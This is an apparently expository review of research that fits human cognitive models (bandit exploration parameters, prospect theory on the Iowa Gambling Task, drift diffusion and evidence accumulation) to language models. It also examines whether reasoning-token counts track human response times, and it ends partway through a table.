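Suppose the first machine has paid 5 once and nobody has tried the second. The first has an estimated value of 4.5 and an uncertainty of 3, and the second has an estimated value of 0 and an uncertainty of 10. With parameters fitted to people, the model chooses the second machine 69% of the time. With parameters fitted to GPT-4o mini, it does so 19% of the time, and with parameters fitted to o3-mini at its high thinking setting, 97% of the time.

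The two-machine task had games of ten rounds with fixed average payoffs. The four-machine task lasted 300 rounds, and the averages drifted, so a machine that was poor early could later become the best. The human data came from earlier experiments with 45 and 31 participants. All the prompts included the line "You are a real human agent", so the language models' choices are closer to role-play than to choices of their own.

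| Chooser | β, two machines | φ, two machines | β, four machines | φ, four machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | −0.26 | 0.09 | −7.98 |
| GPT-4o mini, thinking aloud | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.04 | −10.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.27 | −0.22 | 0.14 | −4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3, thinking aloud | 0.32 | 2.55 | 0.09 | −3.46 |
| o3-mini, low thinking | 0.38 | 1.20 | 0.07 | −6.56 |
| o3-mini, high thinking | 0.42 | 2.56 | 0.10 | −4.19 |
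| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | −4.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.11 | −2.93 |
| People | 0.44 | 1.08 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| UCB algorithm | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.06 | −9.98 |

With two machines, thinking raised both β and φ in every pair, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking had almost the same values as people. With four machines whose payoffs drifted, φ stayed negative for every language model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models fail at directed exploration in complex settings.

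The last row of the table undermines that conclusion. UCB (upper confidence bound) is an algorithm that explores deliberately by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each machine's average. The fit captures this in the two-machine task but gives UCB one of the most negative values of φ in the other. UCB treats payoffs as stable, so its uncertainty about a machine it has sampled often stays low. In the fitted model, knowledge goes out of date, so relying on old information looks like avoiding uncertainty. The language models' negative φ could also come from treating payoffs as stable, and Zhang and colleagues note that both UCB and the language models commit early and adjust late.

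φ can also go wrong when β is small, because the choice depends on uncertainty only through the product β·φ. Zhang and colleagues fitted the model to an algorithm that takes the best-looking machine most of the time and a random one otherwise, and so ignores uncertainty altogether. Its φ should be zero. The estimates ran from −4.5 to 27 as the share of random choices rose from 10% to 90%. Their parameter recovery test was successful, but it used simulated choosers with human-like parameters.

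They did test the equations on choosers left out of the fit. In the two-machine task, value alone gave people's choices a typical probability of 67%, and the terms for uncertainty and repetition raised this to 72%. For DeepSeek-R1 they raised it from 70% to 82%, and for GPT-4o mini they made almost no difference. A simpler baseline is missing, though. People and GPT-4o mini both took the machine with the better average about 90% of the time. A rule that says only this would give their choices a typical probability of roughly 68% to 72%, depending on how it treats the first round, so the full model may add little to it. (Leaving out one run of a language model is also an easier test than leaving out a person, because the other runs come from the same network.)

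### Does thinking produce exploration?

More directed exploration did not always improve results. In the ten-round games, thinking aloud raised DeepSeek-V3's average shortfall against the best possible result from 10.9 to 16.6 points, probably because ten rounds leave little time to use what exploration reveals. In the 300-round task, thinking aloud nearly halved the shortfall, from 3,089 to 1,678, close to the human 1,509. DeepSeek-R1 had a shortfall of 1,532 with a φ of −2.46, so φ is a poor guide to how well a chooser copes with drift.

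The result also depends on which cognitive model is used. Zhang and colleagues fitted a second one, which measures how quickly exploration declines as a chooser gains experience. By that measure, o3-mini explored too little, although its φ in the two-machine task was above the human value at both thinking levels.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning strengthened language models' bias against exploration when they repeatedly chose which candidates to test. A second language model rated how strongly each reasoning text expressed an intention to explore. These ratings did not correlate with two of three measures of the reasoning model's actual exploration, but they correlated positively with all three once the model had a tool that estimated uncertainty. Without the tool, the model may have intended to explore but been unable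 to identify the most uncertain candidates.

Instructions also affect a model's choices. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), language models often settled early on a worse machine when their prompts only implied a need to explore. Any fitted φ therefore describes a model together with its prompt, and it could change if the prompt mentioned exploration.

A low β is also hard to interpret. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) examines whether the variability that cognitive models attribute to noise in people is random or follows a pattern the models miss. One way to find out is to repeat an identical game, since a player following a hidden rule should make the same choices again. This is difficult with people because they may remember the first game. An experimenter can give a language model exactly the same history as often as needed, which makes it easy to tell random choices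 from rule-following ones.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

The Iowa Gambling Task is a bandit task with four decks of cards. Two decks pay more per draw but lose money in the long run because their penalties are large. The other two pay less but are better overall because their penalties are smaller. Within each pair, one deck has frequent small penalties and the other has rare large ones.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* used a reworded version with 80 rounds. The five language models it tested, from 2024 and early 2025, wrote down their reasons before each choice, and all outperformed the 120 people who did the task. In the last ten rounds, people drew from the good decks 62% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97%. Claude nearly always drew from the good deck that had rare penalties, while o4-mini usually drew from the other good deck.

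The fitted model combines prospect theory's value function v with a memory rule. After each choice, the model multiplies every deck's value by a fraction δ, then adds v of the latest outcome to the chosen deck's value. The paper calls δ a learning rate, but a high δ means slow forgetting, so I call it retention. The table gives average estimates, with the paper's consistency parameter converted to β.

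| Chooser | Retention (δ) | σ | λ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 1.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.19 | 0.57 |
| o4-mini | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.49 | 1.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.87 | 0.77 |

The clearest difference is in the curvature σ. A penalty ten times as large counts only about twice as much with the human value of σ, but nine times as much with GPT-4o's. Large penalties make the bad decks bad, so this difference alone could explain much of the language models' success. Retention also helps, since an outcome from five rounds ago keeps 18% of its weight for people and 89% for DeepSeek-R1.

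The β estimates are not comparable, however. A deck that is chosen repeatedly builds up to about 3.4 times the value of a single outcome at the human retention rate and 45 times at DeepSeek-R1's, so the same β makes DeepSeek-R1's choices far more deterministic. The median human λ is also only 0.59, far below the classic 2.25. Human parameter values don't transfer well even between human tasks, so a mismatch with a language model may reflect the task as much as the model.

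The same paper's fits to two other tasks show how misleading the comparisons can be. One is the Cambridge Gambling Task, in which participants see ten red and blue boxes, guess which colour hides a coin and bet part of their points. The language models nearly always guessed the more common colour, so the fitted parameter for exaggerating the odds rose to between 4.3 and 5.0, with an upper limit of 5. Even at 5, an unbiased chooser would pick the majority colour only 88% of the time when the boxes are split six to four, so again the equations can't reproduce the observed behaviour. People raised their bets as the odds improved, while most of the language models bet a similar share every time.

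In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, participants match cards by a hidden rule that changes without notice. The parameter for learning from success was 0.9974 for people and between 0.9995 and 0.9997 for four of the language models. This gap is tiny in practice, but the paper reports standardised differences of 17 to 19 because the estimates within each group barely vary. Psychologists usually call a standardised difference of 0.8 large. The estimation procedure settled on a stable answer in all three fits, but the paper compares no rival models and reports no held-out predictions.

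*Value Sensitivity and Outcome Integration* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared five cognitive models on the Iowa task, using choices from 1,763 Chinese students and from language models in the DeepSeek and GLM families. The Value plus Sequential Exploration model described both groups best. It adds to each deck's learned value a separate bonus that grows while the deck goes unchosen. Because the study tested this model against alternatives, it is stronger evidence that human equations transfer to language models. But the researchers first excluded some conditions in which the language model repeated fixed patterns and didn't adapt, including GLM-4-Flash without step-by-step prompting, so the result applies only to runs that already looked like learning.

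Their language models were more sensitive to value than the average student, about as sensitive as the 48 best students, and more consistent than either group. People integrated past outcomes over a longer period than the language models did, which is the opposite of what the previous study found. The two studies used different language models, prompts and equations, and any of these differences could have reversed the result. Until someone fits both cognitive models to the same choices, neither study supports a general claim about how long language models remember rewards.

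### Similar averages, different sequences

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) shows why similar overall choice rates in people and language models can mislead. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people made 100 choices between two options, seeing the outcomes of both after each choice. In one task, the safe option always gave 0, while the risky option gave 1 nine times in ten and −10 otherwise, an expected value of −0.1. People chose the risky option 71% of the time, and the models chose it 74% to 90% of the time. Both the people and the models seemed to give the rare loss too little weight.

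The language models' sequences of choices looked quite different from people's. Horowitz and Plonsky compared both with a rule that takes whichever option gave the higher payoff on the previous trial. The rule has no parameters to fit. Averaged over four tasks, it matched 78% to 91% of the language models' choices but only 67% of people's. A language model that follows this rule takes the risky option about 90% of the time simply because that option gives the higher payoff on 90% of trials.

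After a rare large loss, people were least affected by it three trials later, and then their caution grew again for roughly ten trials. They were also more likely to switch after any surprise. For example, if they had just taken the safe option, they were more likely to try the risky one next after seeing it lose 10 (58%) than after seeing it win (48%). The language models showed neither effect. Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that people are searching for patterns in the outcomes.

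The Rescorla-Wagner model can't produce the delayed caution at any learning rate α, because the weight of an outcome from n trials ago is proportional to (1 − α)ⁿ, which shrinks as n grows. With full feedback and α = 1, the model becomes the previous-trial rule. So although it was built for learning in animals and people, it describes these language models' sequences better than it describes the human ones.

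The implied learning rate near 1 is also far from the 0.09 to 0.33 that Wang and colleagues estimated. The planets task showed only the chosen option's reward, and in many runs the language model rarely tried the other option, so the same model could easily behave differently in the two experiments. It is therefore risky to use a learning rate from one bandit task to predict choices in another.

The strong focus on the latest outcome may be specific to one kind of language model. Both models here were small conversational ones that had to answer with a single character. They didn't follow the average payoffs even in a condition where every prompt listed all the past payoffs. The reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested seemed to use averages when they read finished lists, so they might do the same with payoffs from their own choices.

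## Do language models weigh evidence as accumulation models say?

Accumulation models describe what happens within a single choice, whereas reward-learning models describe how an agent changes from one choice to the next. In these accumulation models, someone judging whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right adds up noisy evidence and answers once the total clearly favours one side. The best known is the drift diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff published in 1978. It predicts both which option a person picks and how long they take, while the softmax rule predicts only which option they pick.

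### The drift diffusion model

Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and the task is to work out which side. Tossing it until one side leads by five gives the right answer 88% of the time and takes about 19 tosses on average. Stopping at a lead of two takes about four tosses on average, but the answer is right only 69% of the time. Statisticians call this method of stopping at a fixed lead the sequential probability ratio test, and no other method reaches the same accuracy with fewer tosses on average. *A Normative Theory of Decision Making from Multiple Stimuli* (2026) explains that the drift diffusion model is the limit of this test when the pieces of evidence become very small and very frequent. The model is therefore a standard of good performance as well as a description of behaviour.

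In the continuous version, the evidence X changes over time according to

dX = μ·dt + s·dW

The drift μ is the average rate at which evidence builds up for the correct option, and s scales the random noise dW. The decision ends when X reaches one of two boundaries, a and −a, which represent the two answers. X usually starts at zero, but starting nearer one boundary represents a bias towards that answer. Another parameter, non-decision time, is the time spent on everything other than weighing the evidence, such as reading the question and pressing the key.

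With a starting point of zero, the formulas for accuracy and mean decision time are

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2aμ/s²))

Mean decision time = (a/μ)·[2·P(correct) − 1]

The table uses a noise of 1. Adding the non-decision time to the last column gives the mean response time.

| Drift (μ) | Boundaries | Correct | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | ±1 | 88% | 0.76 |
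| 0.5 | ±2 | 88% | 3.05 |
| 1 | ±2 | 98% | 1.93 |

Stronger evidence makes decisions faster and more accurate. Wider boundaries make them more accurate but slower, which is the speed-accuracy trade-off. The model also predicts that most decisions are fairly quick and a few are very slow. A biased starting point also affects accuracy. With a drift of 0.5 and boundaries at ±1, starting halfway towards the correct answer raises accuracy from 73% to 90%.

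In this simple version, wrong answers take as long as right ones on average. People's often don't, so researchers let some parameters vary from trial to trial. The version that Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *CogFormer*, use has six parameters, two of which measure such variation. (*CogFormer* is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, but it estimates the parameters from other agents' data and makes no choices of its own.)

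Decision times also provide information that choices lack. The formula for accuracy is a softmax in which drift and boundary appear only as a product, so we can't tell from choices alone whether the evidence was strong or the chooser was cautious. But the ratio of drift to boundary equals (2·P(correct) − 1) divided by the mean decision time. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses this relationship to measure how strongly people prefer one option to another. Its example is an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. Their choices hardly vary, but they skip faster when they like a product less.

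Near-deterministic language models pose the same problem. With boundaries at ±1, a drift of 3 gives 99.8% correct choices and a drift of 6 gives more than 99.99%. A hundred choices would probably contain no errors at either drift, but decisions are twice as fast with a drift of 6. If language models had a real counterpart to decision time, researchers could use it to measure preferences that their choices are too consistent to reveal.

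It is less clear how well the drift diffusion model fits people when they choose between gambles than when they make simple perceptual judgements. Hellmann and Pachur note in *When does the drift diffusion model fail in risky choice?* that its fit to response times in risky choice has received limited scrutiny. They tested it on 14 datasets with 1,388 people, using prospect theory to set the drift.

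### What a direct answer lacks

A language model that answers with its first token sends the prompt through a fixed number of layers once, whether the question is easy or hard. Nothing in this process corresponds to a boundary that the model reaches sooner when the evidence is stronger. Lowering the temperature makes choices more consistent, as wider boundaries do in people, but it takes no extra time, so there is no speed-accuracy trade-off.

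The gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers is one possible substitute for decision time. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found smaller gaps on logic problems that people answered more slowly, so the problems that are hard for people also tend to be hard for the models. But the gap is just the log-odds of the choice, so it depends on the same product of drift and boundary and can't separate the two.

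Reasoning models produce varying numbers of reasoning tokens, but these can't simply be treated as decision time, because a model often keeps writing after it has settled on an answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) interrupted models partway through their reasoning and forced them to answer. On average, the models wrote another 760 tokens after their answer had changed for the last time. A researcher could count those tokens as non-decision time, but the standard accumulation model treats non-decision time as roughly constant, and the number of extra tokens may vary between questions.

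The speed-accuracy trade-off is also hard to test in language models. Psychologists can ask people to hurry and check whether the fitted boundaries move closer together while the drift stays the same. For a reasoning model, the obvious equivalent is a smaller reasoning budget. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that the requested budget only loosely controls how much a model reasons, so it measured the tokens the models actually used.

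Comparing different questions can't replace this experiment. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) found that longer reasoning times went with lower success for most models and tasks, and concluded that long reasoning is a sign of struggle. The drift diffusion model predicts the same correlation whenever questions differ in difficulty. In the table above, with boundaries at ±1, the harder question takes longer and gets more wrong answers, even though stopping earlier would lower accuracy on it. A match with human timing wouldn't settle the matter either, because correlations between token counts and human response times don't establish a shared algorithm (*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, 2025).

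### Has anyone fitted the full model?

Searches up to December 2026 found no study that fits the full drift diffusion model jointly to a language model's choices and reasoning lengths. One may exist, but the searches found no direct evidence on whether the drift diffusion equations apply to language models.

The closest work is *Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which models accuracy and reasoning length together. It gives each language model a latent ability and a latent speed, and estimates the correlation between them. The approach extends item response theory, which test designers use to score exams. It can show whether more able models tend to write more or less, but it doesn't derive the answer and its length from one process of accumulating evidence. A successful drift diffusion fit would have to derive both from that process, using the same few parameters.

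Several other papers use the model's name or vocabulary for something else. *Rethinking Human-like Translation Strategy* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents Thinker-DDM, a system that chooses between machine translations. "Drift" starts as the difference in quality score between a translation by GPT-3.5 and one by Microsoft Translator. The system then prompts GPT-3.5 with up to seven translation strategies in random order and adds each new score difference to the total. It stops when the total crosses a boundary, which starts at ±0.05 and shrinks after each prompt. The designers wrote this stopping rule themselves and don't fit it to any model's choices or response times.

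*A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* fits drift-diffusion equations to the internal states of eight language models as they reason, and a 40-dimensional drift explains about half the variance. The equations describe how the states move from sentence to sentence, but not which option a model picks or when it stops. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) uses "drift" for the expected change in the probability that a model's current answer is correct. This drift can turn negative when further reasoning is likely to make a correct answer wrong, and the paper's framework has no decision boundaries.

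### Counting letters

Researchers can still test part of the theory without response times. The drift diffusion model gives every piece of evidence the same weight, regardless of when it arrives. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) tested whether language models do the same.

The models saw one letter per conversational turn and had to choose which of two target letters had appeared more often. In the standard condition there were 40 letters, 22 of one target and 18 of the other. The experimenters filled in the reply "WAIT" after every letter but the last, so each model saw the whole sequence before answering. It then answered either directly or after reasoning, with the same preceding conversation in both cases. Other conditions changed the number of letters, the size of the majority, or the share of irrelevant letters.

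The seven models came from the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6, Gemma 4, Inkling and Nemotron families. They are recent but small, using at most 12 billion parameters per token. Larger models might count better without reasoning.

To see which letters mattered, Xue and colleagues estimated an integration kernel, a set of weights that shows how much evidence at each position moves the final answer. It comes from the regression

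y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_T·x_T

Here y is the model's final score for one target minus its score for the other, T is the number of letters, and b is a constant preference for one of the targets. Each x is +1 if the letter at that position is the first target, −1 if it is the second, and 0 otherwise. A perfect counter gives every position the same weight w.

Unequal weights can reverse an answer. In the sequence E, E, E, H, H, the majority is E. But if the weights are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the Es add up to 0.6 and the Hs to 1.5, so the model answers H.

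Direct answers showed roughly this pattern: the first letters had a little extra weight, the middle letters very little, and the last letters by far the most. This tilt towards recent evidence appeared in every condition. When the models reasoned first, the weights became nearly equal and the answers improved at every sequence length and majority size.

Without reasoning, the models did about as well as an uninformed guess. Their average negative log-likelihood was near 0.69, the score for always giving each letter a 50% probability, and it was higher, and so worse, in all but the two conditions with the largest majorities. Overconfidence can push the score above 0.69 even when half the answers are right.

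Longer sequences made the direct answers worse, even though the majority's lead grew from two letters in 20 to six in 60. A simple accumulator that adds independent noise with each letter should do better with 60 letters than with 20, because the evidence grows in proportion to the number of letters and the noise only with its square root. Forgetting would limit this advantage but wouldn't obviously reverse it. Part of the decline could also reflect growing overconfidence.

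The kernel doesn't reveal why recent letters count more. In a leaky accumulator, which loses old evidence over time, a letter that arrived at time t contributes to the final total in proportion to

w(t)·exp(−(T − t)/τ)

where w(t) is its weight on arrival and τ sets how long evidence lasts. With τ = 10, a letter from ten turns ago keeps 37% of its weight. But the same kernel would result if nothing leaked and the model gave later letters more weight when they arrived. Xue and colleagues therefore treat the kernel as a description of behaviour and don't estimate a leak. The small peak at the start suggests that leakage alone isn't enough, because a constant leak would make the first letter count least.

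### What reasoning added, and what it cost

Xue and colleagues tested whether reasoning had evened out the weights by letting the final step draw equally on all the letters. In four models, they measured attention, which is how much a network draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one. At the final answer, attention to the original letters was still concentrated on the first and last ones. In the transcripts they examined, the models went back through the letters, wrote down running counts, and attended partly to those counts when answering.

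Xue and colleagues conclude that models build a count when they reason but not when they answer directly. That seems plausible, but they selected the detailed transcripts as illustrations, and attention to the counts doesn't prove that the counts caused the answer. They also didn't check whether the network already held a running count that it didn't use when answering directly. Supplying a false count partway through the reasoning would be a better test.

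The number of reasoning tokens rose sharply with the number of letters in every model. It fell much less as the majority grew, and irrelevant letters made little difference. A drift diffusion process would stop sooner when the evidence is stronger, whereas the time needed to recount the whole list depends mainly on its length. In this task, reasoning length therefore looks more like the running time of a counting program than the time needed to reach a boundary.

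The task favoured that result, because the models began to reason only after all the letters had arrived. A second experiment let them stop early. Each model played ten games of 20 letters in one conversation, without reasoning, and was told after each game whether it had been right. About 12% of games ended before the last letter, but Xue and colleagues didn't fit a boundary to these early answers.

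Feedback didn't improve the models' performance. Over the ten games, they gave less probability to the correct answer while their choices became less random, and they put even more weight on the last letter. One reason may be that a model that is right about half the time can learn little about whether its method works from being told an answer is correct. The conversation also got longer with each game, which alone might have caused the decline.

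The paper contrasts the models with humans and animals, which it describes as doing such simple computations automatically. But it included no human group, and people also weigh evidence unevenly in some experiments. Many people shown 22 Es and 18 Hs one at a time would probably count them deliberately, much as the models did in their reasoning. The recency effect in the models' direct answers departs from perfect accumulation, but it hasn't yet been shown to differ from what people do.

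### The four-button task

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* includes a human group and lets participants choose what evidence to collect. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, while the other three show red and green equally often. A player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, then says which button is biased. Up to three buttons are hidden in each round, so the player can't always press the one they prefer. Only the final answer earns or loses points.

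The researchers tested 46 people, who played 100 games each, and language models under 36 conditions. The models were mostly from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Eight of them played at both low and high reasoning effort.

Bayes' rule gives the ideal way to use the evidence. Each red result multiplies the odds that a button is the biased one by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each green result by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A green result is therefore much stronger evidence against a button than a red one is for it. In one 15-round game, button C gave five reds and two greens, A gave three reds and one green, and B and D each gave one of each. The probability of being the biased button is 44% for A, 29% for C and 14% each for B and D, so A is the best answer even though C showed more reds.

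The optimal agent chooses the most probable button at the end. It also presses the most probable visible button in every round, because no other way of collecting evidence does better with these odds. It succeeds in 68% of games on average, and its success rate rises from 42% with two rounds to 83% with fifteen.

An agent can do worse than the optimal agent by collecting poor evidence or by using its evidence badly. To separate the two, the researchers calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have succeeded with the evidence each agent collected. Sampling loss is the optimal agent's success rate minus the perfect reasoner's, and inference loss is the perfect reasoner's success rate minus the agent's own.

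People lost 1.5 percentage points at sampling and 5.8 at inference. With extended reasoning, the language models lost an average of 5.1 points at sampling and 2.9 at inference. Both groups therefore succeeded in about 60% of games, but for different reasons, which success rates alone would not have shown.

Extended reasoning reduced inference loss by 10.9 points but sampling loss by only 3.0. Every language model lost more at sampling than people did, although the difference was not reliable for Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning. Too little computation probably doesn't explain this. At high effort, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b used roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens on each button press and 2,000 to 5,000 on the final answer, yet reasoning improved the final answer more than the button presses.

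### Memory and sharpness

The researchers also fitted a cognitive model in which evidence can fade. Each button has a score h, the sum of the evidence for it, measured in log-odds. A memory parameter f sets how much each round counts:

- If f = 0, all rounds count equally.
- If f is positive, evidence that is n rounds old has a weight of exp(−f·n), so recent rounds dominate.
- If f is negative, the weight shrinks with each round after the first, so early rounds dominate.

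The probability of naming button k at the end is proportional to exp(β·h(k)) times any fixed preference for that button. This is the softmax rule again, with β setting the sharpness of the final choice. (The paper uses β for memory and κ for sharpness.) At β = 1, an agent with perfect memory names each button with the same probability that the button is the biased one, so it would choose A in 44% of games like the one above. At β = 2, it would choose A in 62% of them.

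| Agent | Sampling loss (points) | Inference loss (points) | Memory (f) | Sharpness (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 | 0.08 | 1.71 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 7.3 | 15.6 | −0.04 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 6.4 | 1.9 | −0.01 | 2.06 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 7.9 | 11.4 | −0.10 | 1.23 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 4.1 | 1.2 | −0.02 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, low effort | 7.4 | 22.8 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
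| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high effort | 4.6 | 2.2 | −0.06 | 1.74 |

High effort reduced memory loss and made the final choice follow the remembered evidence more consistently. For GPT-5, most of the gain seems to come from this consistency, because its fitted memory was already nearly perfect at low effort. Gemini 2.5 Flash also forgot less at high effort. At low effort, it gave a result from ten rounds earlier only about 8% of its original weight, compared with 44% for people.

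Low-effort models didn't all err in the same direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured recent evidence, as direct answers did in the letter-counting task, but gpt-oss-20b favoured early evidence so strongly (f = −2.34) that the second round counted only a tenth as much as the first. In the example game, it wrote in its reasoning that C had been red twice and answered C, ignoring most of what followed. Its f value is uncertain, because memory is hard to estimate when final choices are nearly random, and gpt-oss-20b had a β of only 0.25. Even so, it would be wrong to assume that language models generally favour recent evidence.

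The human values also warrant some caution because they come from a single fit to all 46 people, whose success rates ranged from about 37% to 77%.

### How good is the fit?

The fitted model predicted held-out games better than a baseline for all 38 agents (36 language-model conditions, the pooled human group and the optimal agent), by an average of 6.29 units of log-likelihood per game. This was a weak baseline, since it used only how often each agent chose each button.

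If the baseline also ignored which buttons were hidden, most of the improvement could come from that information. In this task, picking at random among the visible buttons beats picking at random among all four by about 6.5 units per game, without any accumulation of evidence. The results for poor players also suggest this. Centaur 70B's success rate was near chance, but its improvement was 6.15, almost as large as the 6.52 for people. A better baseline would use which buttons were visible but not the colours they had shown.

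The simulations are more convincing. When the researchers ran the fitted models on new games, the simulated agents' inference losses correlated at 0.95 with those of the real agents, and their sampling losses at 0.75. The reward-learning model that Sohail and colleagues fitted failed this kind of test. The accumulation model therefore captures at least how well each agent uses its evidence, though it captures how the agent collects that evidence somewhat less well.

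Learning to predict the next choice in human transcripts apparently didn't teach Centaur to weigh evidence it had collected itself. Both sizes of Centaur performed near chance, no better than comparable Llama models, and their fitted parameters showed forgetful memory and low sharpness, far from the human values. Centaur had to answer with a single token, as it does when it predicts people's choices.

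An accumulation model can fit a language model's choices well even if the language model uses a different procedure. In the example game, gpt-oss-20b reached the right answer at high effort by comparing the share of reds, 75% for A and 71% for C, instead of using Bayes' rule. The two methods can disagree when one button has been pressed more than another. A button that was red on its only press has a higher share of reds than one that was red nine times out of ten, but the second is 22 times as likely as the first to be the biased one. The methods often agree, though, so the fitted memory can be close to perfect even if the language model never calculates the odds.

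### A look inside one model

The researchers then examined whether the internal activity of gpt-oss-20b changed as the fitted model predicted. They recorded its activations over 50 games at each effort level, averaging over the last five tokens of its reasoning in every round. A linear probe could predict gpt-oss-20b's choice from these activations with an R² above 0.8. A probe trained at one effort level failed to predict choices at the other, so gpt-oss-20b seems to represent choices differently at the two levels.

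In the example game, the evidence switched from favouring C to favouring A around round 11. At high effort, the activations started close to those typical of choosing C, and from round 14 they were closest to those typical of choosing A. At low effort, they stayed close to those typical of choosing C throughout. The fitted memory parameters had predicted both patterns.

This comparison covers one game, and the researchers acknowledge that it is correlational. They also recorded activations from the last five tokens of a model's reasoning. By then the model has often already named the button it will choose, so the activations may reflect that choice more than any accumulated evidence. Recording them earlier in each round, or altering them to see whether the choice changes, would test the accumulation account more directly.

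## Does reasoning length behave like human response time?

Researchers have mostly asked whether reasoning models write more tokens on problems that take people longer, which is simpler to test than fitting a full accumulation model to reasoning lengths. If the models do, token counts might partly replace the response times that direct answers lack.

MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains why researchers count tokens instead of seconds. Processing time depends more on the hardware than on how much work a problem takes. Faster chips shorten the time a model takes to write the same text, but they don't change the number of tokens in it.

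### The 2025 study

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared people with DeepSeek-R1 on seven kinds of problem: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive reasoning about short stories, and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another and applies it to a new grid.

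DeepSeek-R1 wrote more on the problems that took people longer. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.57 within a task and a correlation of 0.97 between task averages. The second figure rests on only seven task averages, so it is less impressive than it looks. Arithmetic was the quickest task and ARC the slowest for both people and the model, and almost any measure of work would put those two in that order.

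A correlation within a task shows that the model tends to write more tokens on problems that take people longer. It doesn't show that people and models stop thinking for the same reason, or that writing more makes an answer more accurate. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that the 2025 study's argument assumes a causal link. When they changed the effort setting of gpt-oss-120b, its accuracy hardly changed in five of six tasks. De Varda and colleagues replied that the correlation is a regularity worth explaining, whatever algorithm produces it.

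### Removing the effect of question length

Longer questions take people longer to read, and they may also give a model more to write about. Token counts and response times could therefore correlate even if neither depended on difficulty. A partial correlation removes this effect. The researcher predicts each item's response time and token count from its length, then correlates the errors of the two predictions. The result shows whether items that take people unusually long *for their length* also tend to get unusually many tokens.

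If r(T,N) is the correlation between response time T and token count N, and L is the length of the question, the partial correlation is

[r(T,N) − r(T,L)·r(N,L)] / √([1 − r(T,L)²]·[1 − r(N,L)²])

Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found a correlation of 0.67 between length and human response time. If length also correlated at 0.5 with token count, length alone would produce a correlation of about 0.33 between token count and response time. Controlling for length would reduce that correlation to zero, and would reduce a raw correlation of 0.60 to 0.41.

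### Choosing the better explanation

Arthur's task was abductive reasoning, finding the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The solver chooses between two explanations: Alec jumped up in front of everyone, or his phone rang during a performance. The experiment used 160 such items, and each of the 120 participants answered 40.

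After controlling for length, the correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained for long reasoning but was asked to think step by step, reached 0.20. DeepSeek-R1, which was built on V3, reached 0.33, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Training for reasoning may therefore matter less for this correlation than the 2025 study suggests, at least on everyday stories.

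Arthur chose the task because its items have no formal features that reveal their difficulty, whereas some forms of syllogism are known to be hard. A model therefore cannot judge an item's difficulty from its form, but other cues remain, since both people and models can notice when two explanations are almost equally plausible.

Single runs also understate the link. When Arthur averaged the token counts of 25 runs of gpt-oss-20b at its recommended temperature, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. The 0.41 came from one run at temperature zero, so both the temperature and the number of runs changed, but averaging probably caused much of the increase by removing noise, as it does with human response times.

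### Judging offensive posts

*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* extended the question to judgements with no correct answer. The study first appeared in 2025, and by November 2026 it covered six models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. People and models saw pairs of invented social media posts and chose the one more likely to break a hate speech policy. Some pairs were designed to be harder by having the same slur in both posts, so that the slur didn't help in choosing between them.

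People took 31% longer on these pairs, and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning tokens. The strength of the correlation depended on how *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* grouped the decisions.

| What is compared | Number of groups | Correlation, six models | Highest possible, given noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decisions | none | 0.15–0.19 | not known |
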